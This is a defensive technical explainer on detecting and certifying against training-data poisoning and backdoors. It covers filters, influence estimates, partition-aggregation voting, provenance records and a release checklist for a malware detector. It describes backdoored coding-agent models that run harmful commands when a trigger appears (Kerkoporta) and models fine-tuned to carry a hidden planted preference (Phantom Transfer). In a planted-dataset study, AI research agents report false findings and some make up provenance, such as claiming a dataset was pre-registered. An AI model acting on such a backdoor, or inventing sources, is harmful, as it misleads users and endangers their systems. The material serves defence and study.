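An attacker can also avoid creating the gap between the averages. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned images have correct labels and no visible trigger. For each attack, the researchers told the filter which class was poisoned. Of the 800 images, 100 were poisoned, and the filter was allowed to flag 135. In most attacks it flagged no poisoned images, although a random selection of 135 would have included about 17. The poisoned images were apparently more typical of the class than many clean ones.

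### Tracing a bad output to training examples

Unlike the four methods above, influence estimation requires an example of the model's misbehaviour, such as a fraudulent invoice that the filter delivered. It estimates which training examples made that output more likely. Measuring this exactly would require removing each training example in turn and retraining the model. Influence estimates approximate the result from gradients, which describe how the loss changes when the model's weights change slightly.

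The basic idea takes one step of algebra. Let g_i be the gradient of the loss on training example i, and g_z the gradient of the loss on the bad output z. A training step on example i changes the weights by −η × g_i, where η is the learning rate, so the loss on z changes by about

−η × (g_i · g_z).

If the product g_i · g_z is large and positive, training on example i made the bad output more likely. The developer ranks the examples by their total effect and reads those at the top. More elaborate versions, such as the influence functions that Koh and Liang proposed in 2017, also account for how the rest of the data would pull the weights back.

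The method depends on somebody noticing a bad output and on a few examples accounting for most of it. Tran and colleagues note that influence functions do not directly apply to backdoors, because a backdoor causes no errors on typical test examples. Chen and colleagues make the same objection to older defences that measure each example's effect on test performance. Influence estimates are therefore more useful after an incident, or after a search of the model has produced a likely trigger. They are less useful when thousands of poisoned examples each contribute a little, because those examples may not rank far above ordinary ones.

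### Why rare poison is expensive to find

Suppose that 250 of 10 million documents are poisoned, and that a filter catches 99% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It flags about 248 poisoned documents and 10,000 clean ones. Only 2.4% of the roughly 10,250 flagged documents are poisoned. In general, if p is the share of poisoned documents, r the filter's recall and f its false-alarm rate, then

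share of flagged documents that are poisoned = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f).

For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.0025%, or one in 40,000. The neighbour check shows the same effect on a small scale. It found nearly all of the 50 poisoned images in each set, but it also removed about 300 clean ones (0.6% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images), so only about one in seven of the images it removed was poisoned.

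At a minute per document, reading 10,250 documents would take one person more than four working weeks. Clean data would produce about 10,000 flags, so the developer could infer an attack from the extra 248 only if they knew the false-alarm rate to within about 2.5%. A second filter with 99% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would reduce the flagged documents to about 345, 71% of them poisoned. But this assumes that the two filters make independent mistakes, and both may flag the same odd but clean documents.

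Deleting everything the first filter flags would take much less work than reading it. This would remove 0.1% of the data and leave two or three poisoned documents, far fewer than Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoor. But the deleted documents are unlikely to be a random selection, and could include much of the material in a rare dialect or on a rare disease. The developer would also never learn that somebody had attacked the data. An attacker who expected the filter could plant 25,000 documents so that about 250 survived, or write documents that the filter doesn't recognize.

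### Phantom Transfer

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested filters against poisoned data that looks harmless. The data consists of about 52,000 everyday questions with short answers, and a model fine-tuned on it develops a positive bias towards a chosen subject. The four main subjects were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom.

Draganov and colleagues asked each model 50 versions of "Name your favourite ...", with a suitable category in the gap, and measured success by how often it named the subject. A broader count also accepted closely related answers, such as "Christianity" for "Catholicism". Models trained on clean data scored close to zero even on the broader count.

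The experiment covered 11 treatments of the data, including a control that removed 10% of the examples at random. Some of the others used information that no real defender would have. One judge was a language model that had been told the subject and how the attack worked, and the poison classifier was trained on examples of the actual poison. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, named the exact subject after training on the treated data.

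| Treatment of the data | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Unusual word frequencies, ordinary reference data | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
| Unusual word frequencies, clean version of the same data | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Language-model judge, uninformed | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| Language-model judge, informed | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
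| Paraphrasing every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| SPECTRE, a refinement of spectral signatures | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
| Isolation forest, a general outlier detector | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

With only 50 questions, two results have to differ by roughly 20 points to rule out chance. By that standard, most of the treatments had no measurable effect. Draganov and colleagues call the effect of the strongest defences marginal, which understates how much paraphrasing helped for three of the subjects. But a model that names Reagan in a quarter of its answers still has much of the planted preference.

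The word-frequency filters and the judges flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, about the rate at which they flagged clean ones. Both methods can detect some poisoning, since their uninformed versions found every poisoned example in an older backdoor dataset with an obvious trigger word.

The results for activation clustering and spectral signatures are weaker evidence because both methods look for an unusual minority within a mostly clean class, and every example in these training sets was poisoned. This setup corresponds to a dishonest supplier providing the whole dataset. In a separate experiment, the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples and not on their number, so a few hundred such examples in a huge collection might do nothing.

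Draganov and colleagues also built a backdoor version, in which the model favours Catholicism mainly when the question mentions Reagan. Half of that training data was clean, and neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing removed the backdoor. With the simpler attack, asking the finished model direct questions made an AI judge suspicious in 100% of trials, compared with 30% for the clean model. Direct questions were much less effective on models with the backdoor.

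### Stopping training early

A developer who can't find the poison can try to stop the model from learning it. Wan and colleagues found that accuracy on ordinary texts rose quickly during training, while the "James Bond" attack took longer to work. Stopping after two epochs instead of ten reduced the misclassification rate from 92.8% to 21.4% and lowered validation accuracy by 4.5%. Training for all ten epochs at a tenth of the learning rate did worse on both measures, with a misclassification rate of 29.9% and an 8.0% drop in validation accuracy.

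Validation accuracy is still rising at the point where training should stop, so the developer can see that stopping early reduces accuracy. Without the trigger, however, the developer cannot measure how much of the attack has been prevented. Early stopping also assumes that the model learns the poison more slowly than the task. For the image backdoors in *BackdoorBench*, the model usually learned the poison faster, and stopping early would have reduced accuracy while leaving the backdoor in place.

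### Voting over separately trained models

None of these measures guarantees anything. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, give a guarantee that holds whatever the poisoned examples look like:

1. Use a hash function, a fixed calculation on an example's content, to assign each training example to one of k parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Let all k models classify a new input, and give the answer with the most votes.

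Suppose there are 1,000 models, and 620 of them call a file malicious while 380 call it harmless. Adding or removing one training example changes one part, so it can change at most one model's vote. If that model switches sides, the lead shrinks by two. After 119 such changes, the worst possible result is 501 to 499, and the answer is still "malicious". With 120, the vote could be tied, and the answer would depend on the rule for breaking ties. If ties go against the original winner, the guarantee covers 119 changes:

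bound = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − 1) / 2, rounded down.

If ties go to the original winner, the formula has no "− 1" and the bound is 120. Altering an example counts as removing one and adding another, which may affect two parts, so the bound of 119 covers only 59 altered examples.

The proof holds only if the hash uses nothing but the example itself and training is repeatable. Otherwise, one added example could move many others to different parts, or a model whose part is unchanged could vote differently. Making training repeatable requires a fixed order and fixed random numbers.

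The guarantee applies even if the training data is already poisoned. If the data contains up to 119 added examples, removing them would not change the 620-to-380 answer. This also holds for an input with a backdoor trigger, even if the trigger is unknown. If 100 planted examples have changed the answer to some input, the bound for that input must be below 100. A system can therefore compute the bound whenever it produces an answer and send answers with a low bound to a person.

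The guarantee applies to one prediction at a time because the lead varies between inputs. A typical malicious file might get 990 votes out of 1,000, while an unusual one might get 510 and have a bound of only 9 or 10. An attacker can choose an input with a narrow lead, so a high median bound doesn't protect every file. The guarantee also covers only whether the answer would stay the same, not whether it is right. A label error that affects every part of the training data could make all 1,000 models wrong.

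### What the guarantee costs

Each model is trained on only a fraction of the data, so it is less accurate than one trained on all of it. Voting recovers some of the lost accuracy. In Levine and Feizi's results, the median bound is the number of added or removed examples at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and covered by the guarantee.

| Data | Models | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median bound |
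|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | None |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

On the easy digits, using thousands of models reduced accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy with 50 models was more than 20 points below the 92–93% of Tran and colleagues' network, which had a different design. In return, the median bound was nine images out of 50,000. Adding more models made the results worse, because weaker models disagree more and the winning class's lead shrinks.

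The defence loses much less accuracy if the developer trusts the images and doubts only the labels. All the models can then learn their representation from the whole set of unlabelled images, and only the labels need to be divided among them. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, this version was 89.02% accurate and had a median bound of 392 changed labels.

The loss is probably largest for rare groups, because a defense that stops 119 planted examples from changing an answer also stops 119 genuine ones. If a malware collection had only five files from some family, at most five of 1,000 models would be trained on any of them, and the vote would depend on what the other models had learned from different malware.

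### How far recent work has scaled the guarantee

In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) question whether so many models are necessary. Levine and Feizi assume that one changed label can flip a model's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead calculate how many changes each model can withstand, then find the fewest changes an attacker needs to overturn the ensemble's vote. In one setup on CIFAR-10, the median bound was 219 changed labels with 10 models and 173 with 1,000. On the digits, it was 356 with 12 models and 82 with 1,200.

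This advantage appeared only with settings that made each model respond weakly to individual examples. The calculation also covers only changed labels and assumes the images are unaltered. It is exact only for infinitely wide networks, so it is approximate for real ones.

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extended voting to language models. They divided 50,000 examples of an agent calling software tools into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a separate model with about a billion parameters on each part. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different tool. The vote was right 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. On one graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the models in parallel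 would restore the speed but require far more hardware.

Longer texts are harder to protect, because the models vote on each token and one changed token alters the context for every later token. Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 copies of OLMo-1B, a small language model, each on a separate part of a collection of human preferences. With ordinary voting, the guarantee covered an average of 6.14 tokens from the start of an answer when one example was changed, and half a token when nine were changed.

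Voting can still help where the guarantee no longer applies. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preferences to make the models bring up Tesla, the attack worked 48.9% of the time on a single OLMo-1B and 5.7% of the time on a vote of 20 models. No guarantee based on 20 models covers that much poison, so a different attack might have succeeded more often.

Two other extensions have similar limits. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) provides guarantees for large pretrained models that learn a new task from a few examples. On a version of ImageNet, 92% of predictions were correct and guaranteed against three poisoned examples, but none were against five. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies voting to networks that classify linked items. Dividing the labels into 100 parts reduced accuracy to just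 over 20%, but also using the unlabelled data restored it to 70–80%.

Ghitu and Wicker's guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. If the original model was already poisoned, all 500 copies start out poisoned and may vote for the same poisoned output. Extending the guarantee to pretraining would be very expensive. Withstanding 250 planted documents among 10 million would require about 500 models, each trained from scratch on about 20,000 documents, even if all the models would otherwise agree.

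The number of poisoned documents may also be the wrong measure of an attacker's power, since someone who controls one website can publish thousands of pages. A developer could assign all the pages from one source to the same part, and the bound would then be on the number of corrupted sources instead of documents. That works only if the developer knows where each page came from and the attacker can't pass one source off as many.

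## Tracing the data's origin and deciding on release

To limit what one source can contribute, a developer has to know where each item came from. This is part of the item's provenance, which also records everyone who has changed it since. No test of the model can supply this record, because the same file produces the same model whether it came from a national laboratory or an anonymous account. Although provenance doesn't establish that a file or its label is right, it narrows down who could have corrupted them, and after an incident the developer can use it to find what else the same person touched.

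### Recording sources and fixing versions

In a malware collection, a useful provenance record for a file lists its source, the date it arrived, who or what labelled it and on what evidence, every later change with the old value, and the training runs that used it. If a detector begins to miss one malware family, the developer can look up that family's training files. If one upload account supplied most of those labelled harmless, the developer can then inspect everything else from that account. Without the records, the developer would have to search the whole collection. But a record identifies only the account, not the person using it, and a file's label can be false even when its record is accurate.

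An attacker who can edit the records can also cover up the attack. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and other agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, therefore recommends a signed ledger to which people can only add entries. In a common design, each entry contains a hash of the one before it, so if somebody alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. This reveals changes to existing entries, but it can't stop anyone from adding a false one.

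A hash of the whole dataset identifies its version, so a developer who recomputes it before training can tell whether the file is the same one that somebody checked earlier. This check will not detect an attacker who replaces both the dataset and the hash published next to it. The hash also covers only the file itself, so if the dataset is a list of web addresses, the pages can change while the hash stays the same.

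A matching hash doesn't show who approved the file. NSA recommends digital signatures for this purpose, with the creator signing the original and each person who revises it signing their revision. A valid signature shows that someone with the signer's key approved exactly this version, but that person may have been mistaken or dishonest, or may have stolen the key. The agencies give a similar warning about content credentials, which are signed metadata about the origin and editing of a picture or recording. The credentials help people judge whether the content is authentic, but can't show by themselves that it is true.

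### Capping sources and separating the test data

A cap on each source's contribution forces an attacker to control more sources. The backdoor that Souly and colleagues studied took 250 documents, so if a developer accepts at most ten documents from any website, the attacker needs 25 websites, which is more work but still feasible. A cap gives little protection unless the sources are independent. It also discards legitimate material from sites that have a lot of it.

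An overall cap on each source's share does little to protect small malware families. In a collection of 1.6 million malicious files, a cap of 1% would let one source supply 16,000 files, more than almost any family contains. The developer can also cap each source's share within every family. If other sources have supplied 40 files and no source may exceed 20%, a new source can add at most ten. The developer has to group the files by similarity instead of by label, because malware labelled as harmless carries no family name. Some rare families will have only one source, and then the developer can only record that dependence.

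Different teams should control the training data and the test data. If the training data team can't change the test data, one stolen password is not enough to put the same wrong label in both. If the developers can't read the test files, they can't tune the model to those files. Separate control doesn't remove errors that both teams get from a shared source, such as a wrong label copied from the same antivirus product.

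### Poisoned models and packages

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft article from November, describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which has three of the same authors, tests an attack of this type. The attacker fine-tunes a public model on poisoned examples and publishes it as an improved version. When the trigger appears in something the agent reads, such as a file, the model issues a harmful command and the agent's software executes it.

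The researchers planted backdoors in two models and tested the models in three coding agents. The attack success rate reached 96.2%. Fine-tuning on the poisoned examples made the models worse at programming, but a second round of training recovered most or all of the loss. Some backdoored models even did better than the clean ones on standard benchmarks, so a buyer who chose by benchmark score could choose a poisoned model.

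Hashes and signatures would not help this buyer, because the attacker is the publisher and would supply matching ones. The buyer would need to know what data and training went into every version between the original model and the download, and only the attacker could tell them. Syros and colleagues note that there is no established procedure for certifying that a downloaded checkpoint has no backdoor. It is often easier to get the original model from its developer and fine-tune it in-house.

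In another case that month, reported by Kovacs (2026) in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, two releases of a genuine Microsoft package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, contained a program that stole passwords and access tokens for cloud services. The releases contained malicious code rather than poisoned data, but datasets and models also reach users through public repositories. In this case, a system that accepted only an earlier release with a known hash would not have installed the malicious ones automatically.

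### Planted datasets and AI research agents

AI agents now choose datasets too. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested whether agents would find, use and report a false dataset. The agents faced much the same choice as a developer who finds a training set online, though nobody trained them on this data.

The researchers picked five topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars. For each topic they copied a real dataset and made two false versions, one that contradicted the original finding and one that exaggerated it. They invented rows, altered values or made up a companion dataset, and always added a misleading description. They put the poisoned datasets in private repositories on four popular platforms and made them look public to the agents. One author poisoned the data and another wrote the research prompts, none of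 which mentioned a dataset.

The three agents were Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Each received three differently worded prompts for each topic and each false version, with five repetitions, for a total of 3 × 5 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 450 runs.

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full success: the agent reported false findings without any caveat | 223 | 49.56% |
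| Partial success: the agent reported them with a caveat or some suspicion | 44 | 9.78% |
| No success | 183 | 40.67% |

The agents downloaded the false dataset in 84.22% of runs but flagged a problem in only 27 runs, or 6%. In 23 of those, they attributed the problem to error rather than manipulation. The attack fully succeeded most often with Gemini (62.0%), followed by Claude (55.3%) and Codex (31.3%). Prompts that asked for a more critical analysis reduced the attack's success, largely because the agents downloaded or used the dataset less often. These prompts did not reliably make the agents better at recognizing the dataset as false.

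Some agents made up provenance. One described a false dataset as pre-registered, meaning its creators had published their plan before collecting the data. Another claimed a peer-reviewed paper cited the false dataset, when the paper cited the original. A developer who asks an agent to vet a dataset should open the sources the agent names.

In another 450 runs, the researchers compared a plain prompt with two countermeasures. In one, they told the agent to act as a rigorous, critical scientist. In the other, they added an audit of the data with five checks: whether credible papers use the dataset, how popular it is by downloads and similar measures, whether its statistics look odd, whether it agrees with related datasets, and whether someone may have manipulated it.

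| | Plain prompt | Scientist role | Role and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent used the false dataset | 86.0% | 80.7% | 40.0% |
| Full or partial success | 77.3% | 55.3% | 8.7% |
| Agent flagged the dataset | 8.0% | 30.7% | 77.3% |

Full success fell to 16.67% with the scientist role and to zero with the audit. Zero successes in 150 independent runs would suggest a true rate below about 2%, but these runs are far from independent because they involved only ten false datasets. The upper limit for a new dataset could be much higher.

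The attackers in the study also didn't try to evade the audit. They published no fake papers and did not inflate the popularity figures, although three of the four platforms count a dataset owner's own downloads. An attacker who knew about the five checks would probably do better. The audit still takes little enough effort to be worth running, and its most informative check, comparison with related datasets, is harder to manipulate than a download count.

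### What official guidance and the law ask for

NSA advises organizations to check a dataset before taking it in, sign it on intake and keep suspicious material out of storage. If they permanently alter an item, for example by cropping a picture, they should store it as a new entry and document the change. NSA also says they should consider requiring suppliers to certify formally that their data and models are free of known compromised data. Such a certificate has limited value because it covers only known problems, so an honest supplier can sign it for a dataset whose poison nobody has found. A buyer can learn more from the list of sources on which the certificate is based.

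NIST describes its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), as voluntary guidance on identifying and managing attacks. According to Nextgov's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025), the taxonomy offers specific defences for different attacks, with a warning that such defences are still developing. A supplier that claims to "follow NIST" should therefore say which defences it used and what the results were.

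Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding, requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data and pre-trained components. It doesn't prescribe a particular test or a maximum attack success rate. These obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them days before that date. The law firm Cooley identifies the amending law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for systems that are safety components of regulated products. A malware detector probably won't count as high-risk, so its buyer would have to write any such requirements into the contract.

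### Combining the checks into one trust score

In the planted-dataset study, each agent combined the five audit checks into an overall risk rating without fixed weights. Gyevnár and colleagues later estimated how strongly each check was associated with a high-risk rating. The odds ratio was about 648 for disagreement with related datasets, 145 for odd statistics, 33 for the lack of credible papers and 30 for low popularity. Ratios this large suggest that a bad result on one check nearly determined the rating, so the exact values mean little. They also describe only how the agents reached their ratings and don't measure how often each check was right.

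The rating separated most of the false datasets from real ones, but the researchers had made the false datasets themselves, so this doesn't show that it works against real attackers. In three cases, legitimate data also received a rating that meant it should not be used. Gyevnár and colleagues attribute these false alarms to how the agents combined the checks, since no single check had identified the data as poisoned.

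A different weakness of a fixed formula is that a model can fail one check completely and still pass. Suppose a trust score is the weighted average of several checks, each scored from 0 to 100. A check with weight w can lower the total by at most 100 × w points, however bad its result. With five equally weighted checks, a model that scores 95 on four and 0 on the fifth gets 76, and would pass if the minimum were 75. Average accuracy hides a lost malware family in the same way. Adding checks makes the problem worse, because each then has less weight.

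Missing checks cause another problem. If the fifth check was never done and the formula leaves it out, the same model scores 95. A supplier could then raise the score by refusing access to the training data.

The alternative is to require a model to pass each check before it moves to the next, as Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose for hospitals in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*. The review of the data's provenance comes first, followed by checks of the model's own origin, its resistance to backdoor tests and its clinical performance. If the model fails, they recommend that the hospital investigate further instead of simply rejecting it, because a failure after earlier passes may point to a sophisticated attack. They do not test the proposal.

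Requiring a model to pass every check produces more false alarms than averaging the results. If five independent checks each wrongly fail 5% of sound models, 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%, of sound models will fail at least one. That is tolerable if a failure leads to an investigation. In the planted-dataset study, counting a dataset as detected if any one of the three agents flagged it raised detection with the audit by 18.67 points, to 96%, which suggests that the stricter rule can improve detection.

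### A release report for the malware detector

Suppose a company wants to buy the malware detector that had an overall recall of 94.0% after poisoning. It can run the detector on its own files and has the supplier's list of sources, but the supplier won't share the training data. Before testing, the company writes down its rule for release:

1. If a hash or signature doesn't match, stop.
2. If the detector fails on a group or a trigger, or the test labels prove unreliable, don't release it for the affected use until somebody has fixed the problem and the new version has passed on new files.
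3. If a check is incomplete or not done, release only with a safeguard against what it might have found, and with a named person who accepts the remaining risk.
4. The overall scores must reach their minimum, but they can't make up for a failed check.

The results below are invented for illustration.

| Check | Result | Verdict | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the model and test files | Hashes match the signed ones | Pass | Whether the signed files are sound |
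| Origin of the training data | Documented for 92% of files; the rest are anonymous uploads | Incomplete | The other 8%, and the accuracy of the records |
| Test labels | No malware in 500 relabelled files, drawn from the 8,955 that both label and detector call harmless | Pass | Up to about 54 hidden malicious files, which would put recall at 89% |
| Trusted set | 368 of 400 malicious files caught (92%) | Pass | Differences smaller than the margin of 2.7 points |
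| 50 families chosen in advance, 20 new files each | 49 below the limit of six misses; all 20 files missed in one family | **Fail** | Families with too few files to test |
| 12 candidate triggers, 300 detectable files each | No file escaped detection | Pass | All other triggers, and success rates below 1% |
| Comparison with a trusted earlier version | None available | Not done | Triggers that nobody guessed |
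| Screening of the training data | Supplier refused access | Not done | Poison with no effect on the tested files |

The limit of six misses accounts for testing 50 families. If the detector's true miss rate were 6% in every family, the chance of at least one family reaching the limit would be about 4%. The detector missed all 20 files from the failed family, so its true miss rate for that family is above 86%, with 95% confidence.

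Rule 2 therefore blocks the release. An average of the eight verdicts would have done so less clearly, because four were passes and only one was an outright failure. Meanwhile, the company can run the detector alongside its present one and record its answers without acting on them. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) recommends this kind of silent testing for high-risk medical uses.

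The company reports the family to the supplier, who looks it up in the training records. Thirty of the family's files are labelled "harmless", and all of them came from one anonymous account in a single week. The supplier removes everything from that account and retrains. The account may have belonged to an attacker or to a careless customer, and the supplier can't tell which from the records.

The retrained detector catches 20 out of 20 newly collected files from the family, so its miss rate on that family is probably below 14%. The company repeats the family and trigger tests in full, because retraining can change how the detector classifies other files. Even if the detector passes, rule 3 still applies to the anonymous uploads and the two checks that were not done. The company decides to have a second supplier's detector scan every file that reaches its most sensitive computers, and the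 head of security signs for the remaining risk.

### Monitoring after release

Each computer should check the updated detector's hash before loading it, and the company should keep the previous version so it can roll back. After every update, the company can run the same files through the old and new versions and group the changed answers by family. The NSA considers retesting necessary whenever new data or user feedback enters a model, so a detector that learns from its customers' files needs to be retested routinely.

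Some suppliers change a model on their own servers without giving customers the file, so customers have no hash to compare. Patil and colleagues suggest recording the supplier's version name and the dates of use, and keeping a fixed set of representative outputs where possible. If the same inputs later produce different outputs under the same version name, the customer has reason to ask the supplier why.

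Malware that the detector missed may become recognizable weeks later, once other companies have analysed it. The buyer should therefore rescan files that the detector passed a month earlier, starting with those on which the second detector disagreed. The buyer also needs to rescan a small random sample to catch malware that both detectors missed. If several of the missed files belong to one malware family, the buyer should run a new test on that family, even if overall recall hasn't changed.

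### What to do first when time and access are limited

A tester with one day and no access to the weights or training data can still do the most useful checks. A sensible order is:

1. Compare the file's hash with one obtained separately from the supplier, and ask for the list of data sources. This takes minutes, and a refusal is informative too.
2. List the five or ten groups on which a failure would do the most harm, and test about 20 items from each. The tester should check these items' labels independently, so that the result doesn't depend on the supplier's test set.
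3. Replay real past inputs in an isolated environment, and add a few triggers that an attacker could plausibly place there.
4. Relabel a random sample of the supplier's test set. Until this is done, the tester should give the reported scores little weight.
5. If the weights and a trusted earlier version are available, compare the two.
6. Screen the training data last, because most of what a filter flags will be clean. If the records point to a suspicious source, start with that source instead.

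If there isn't even time for the first two, the buyer can limit what the model is allowed to do. A new detector can send suspicious files to a person but not be allowed to declare any file safe, and a coding agent can work on a copy of a project, without access to passwords or the internet.
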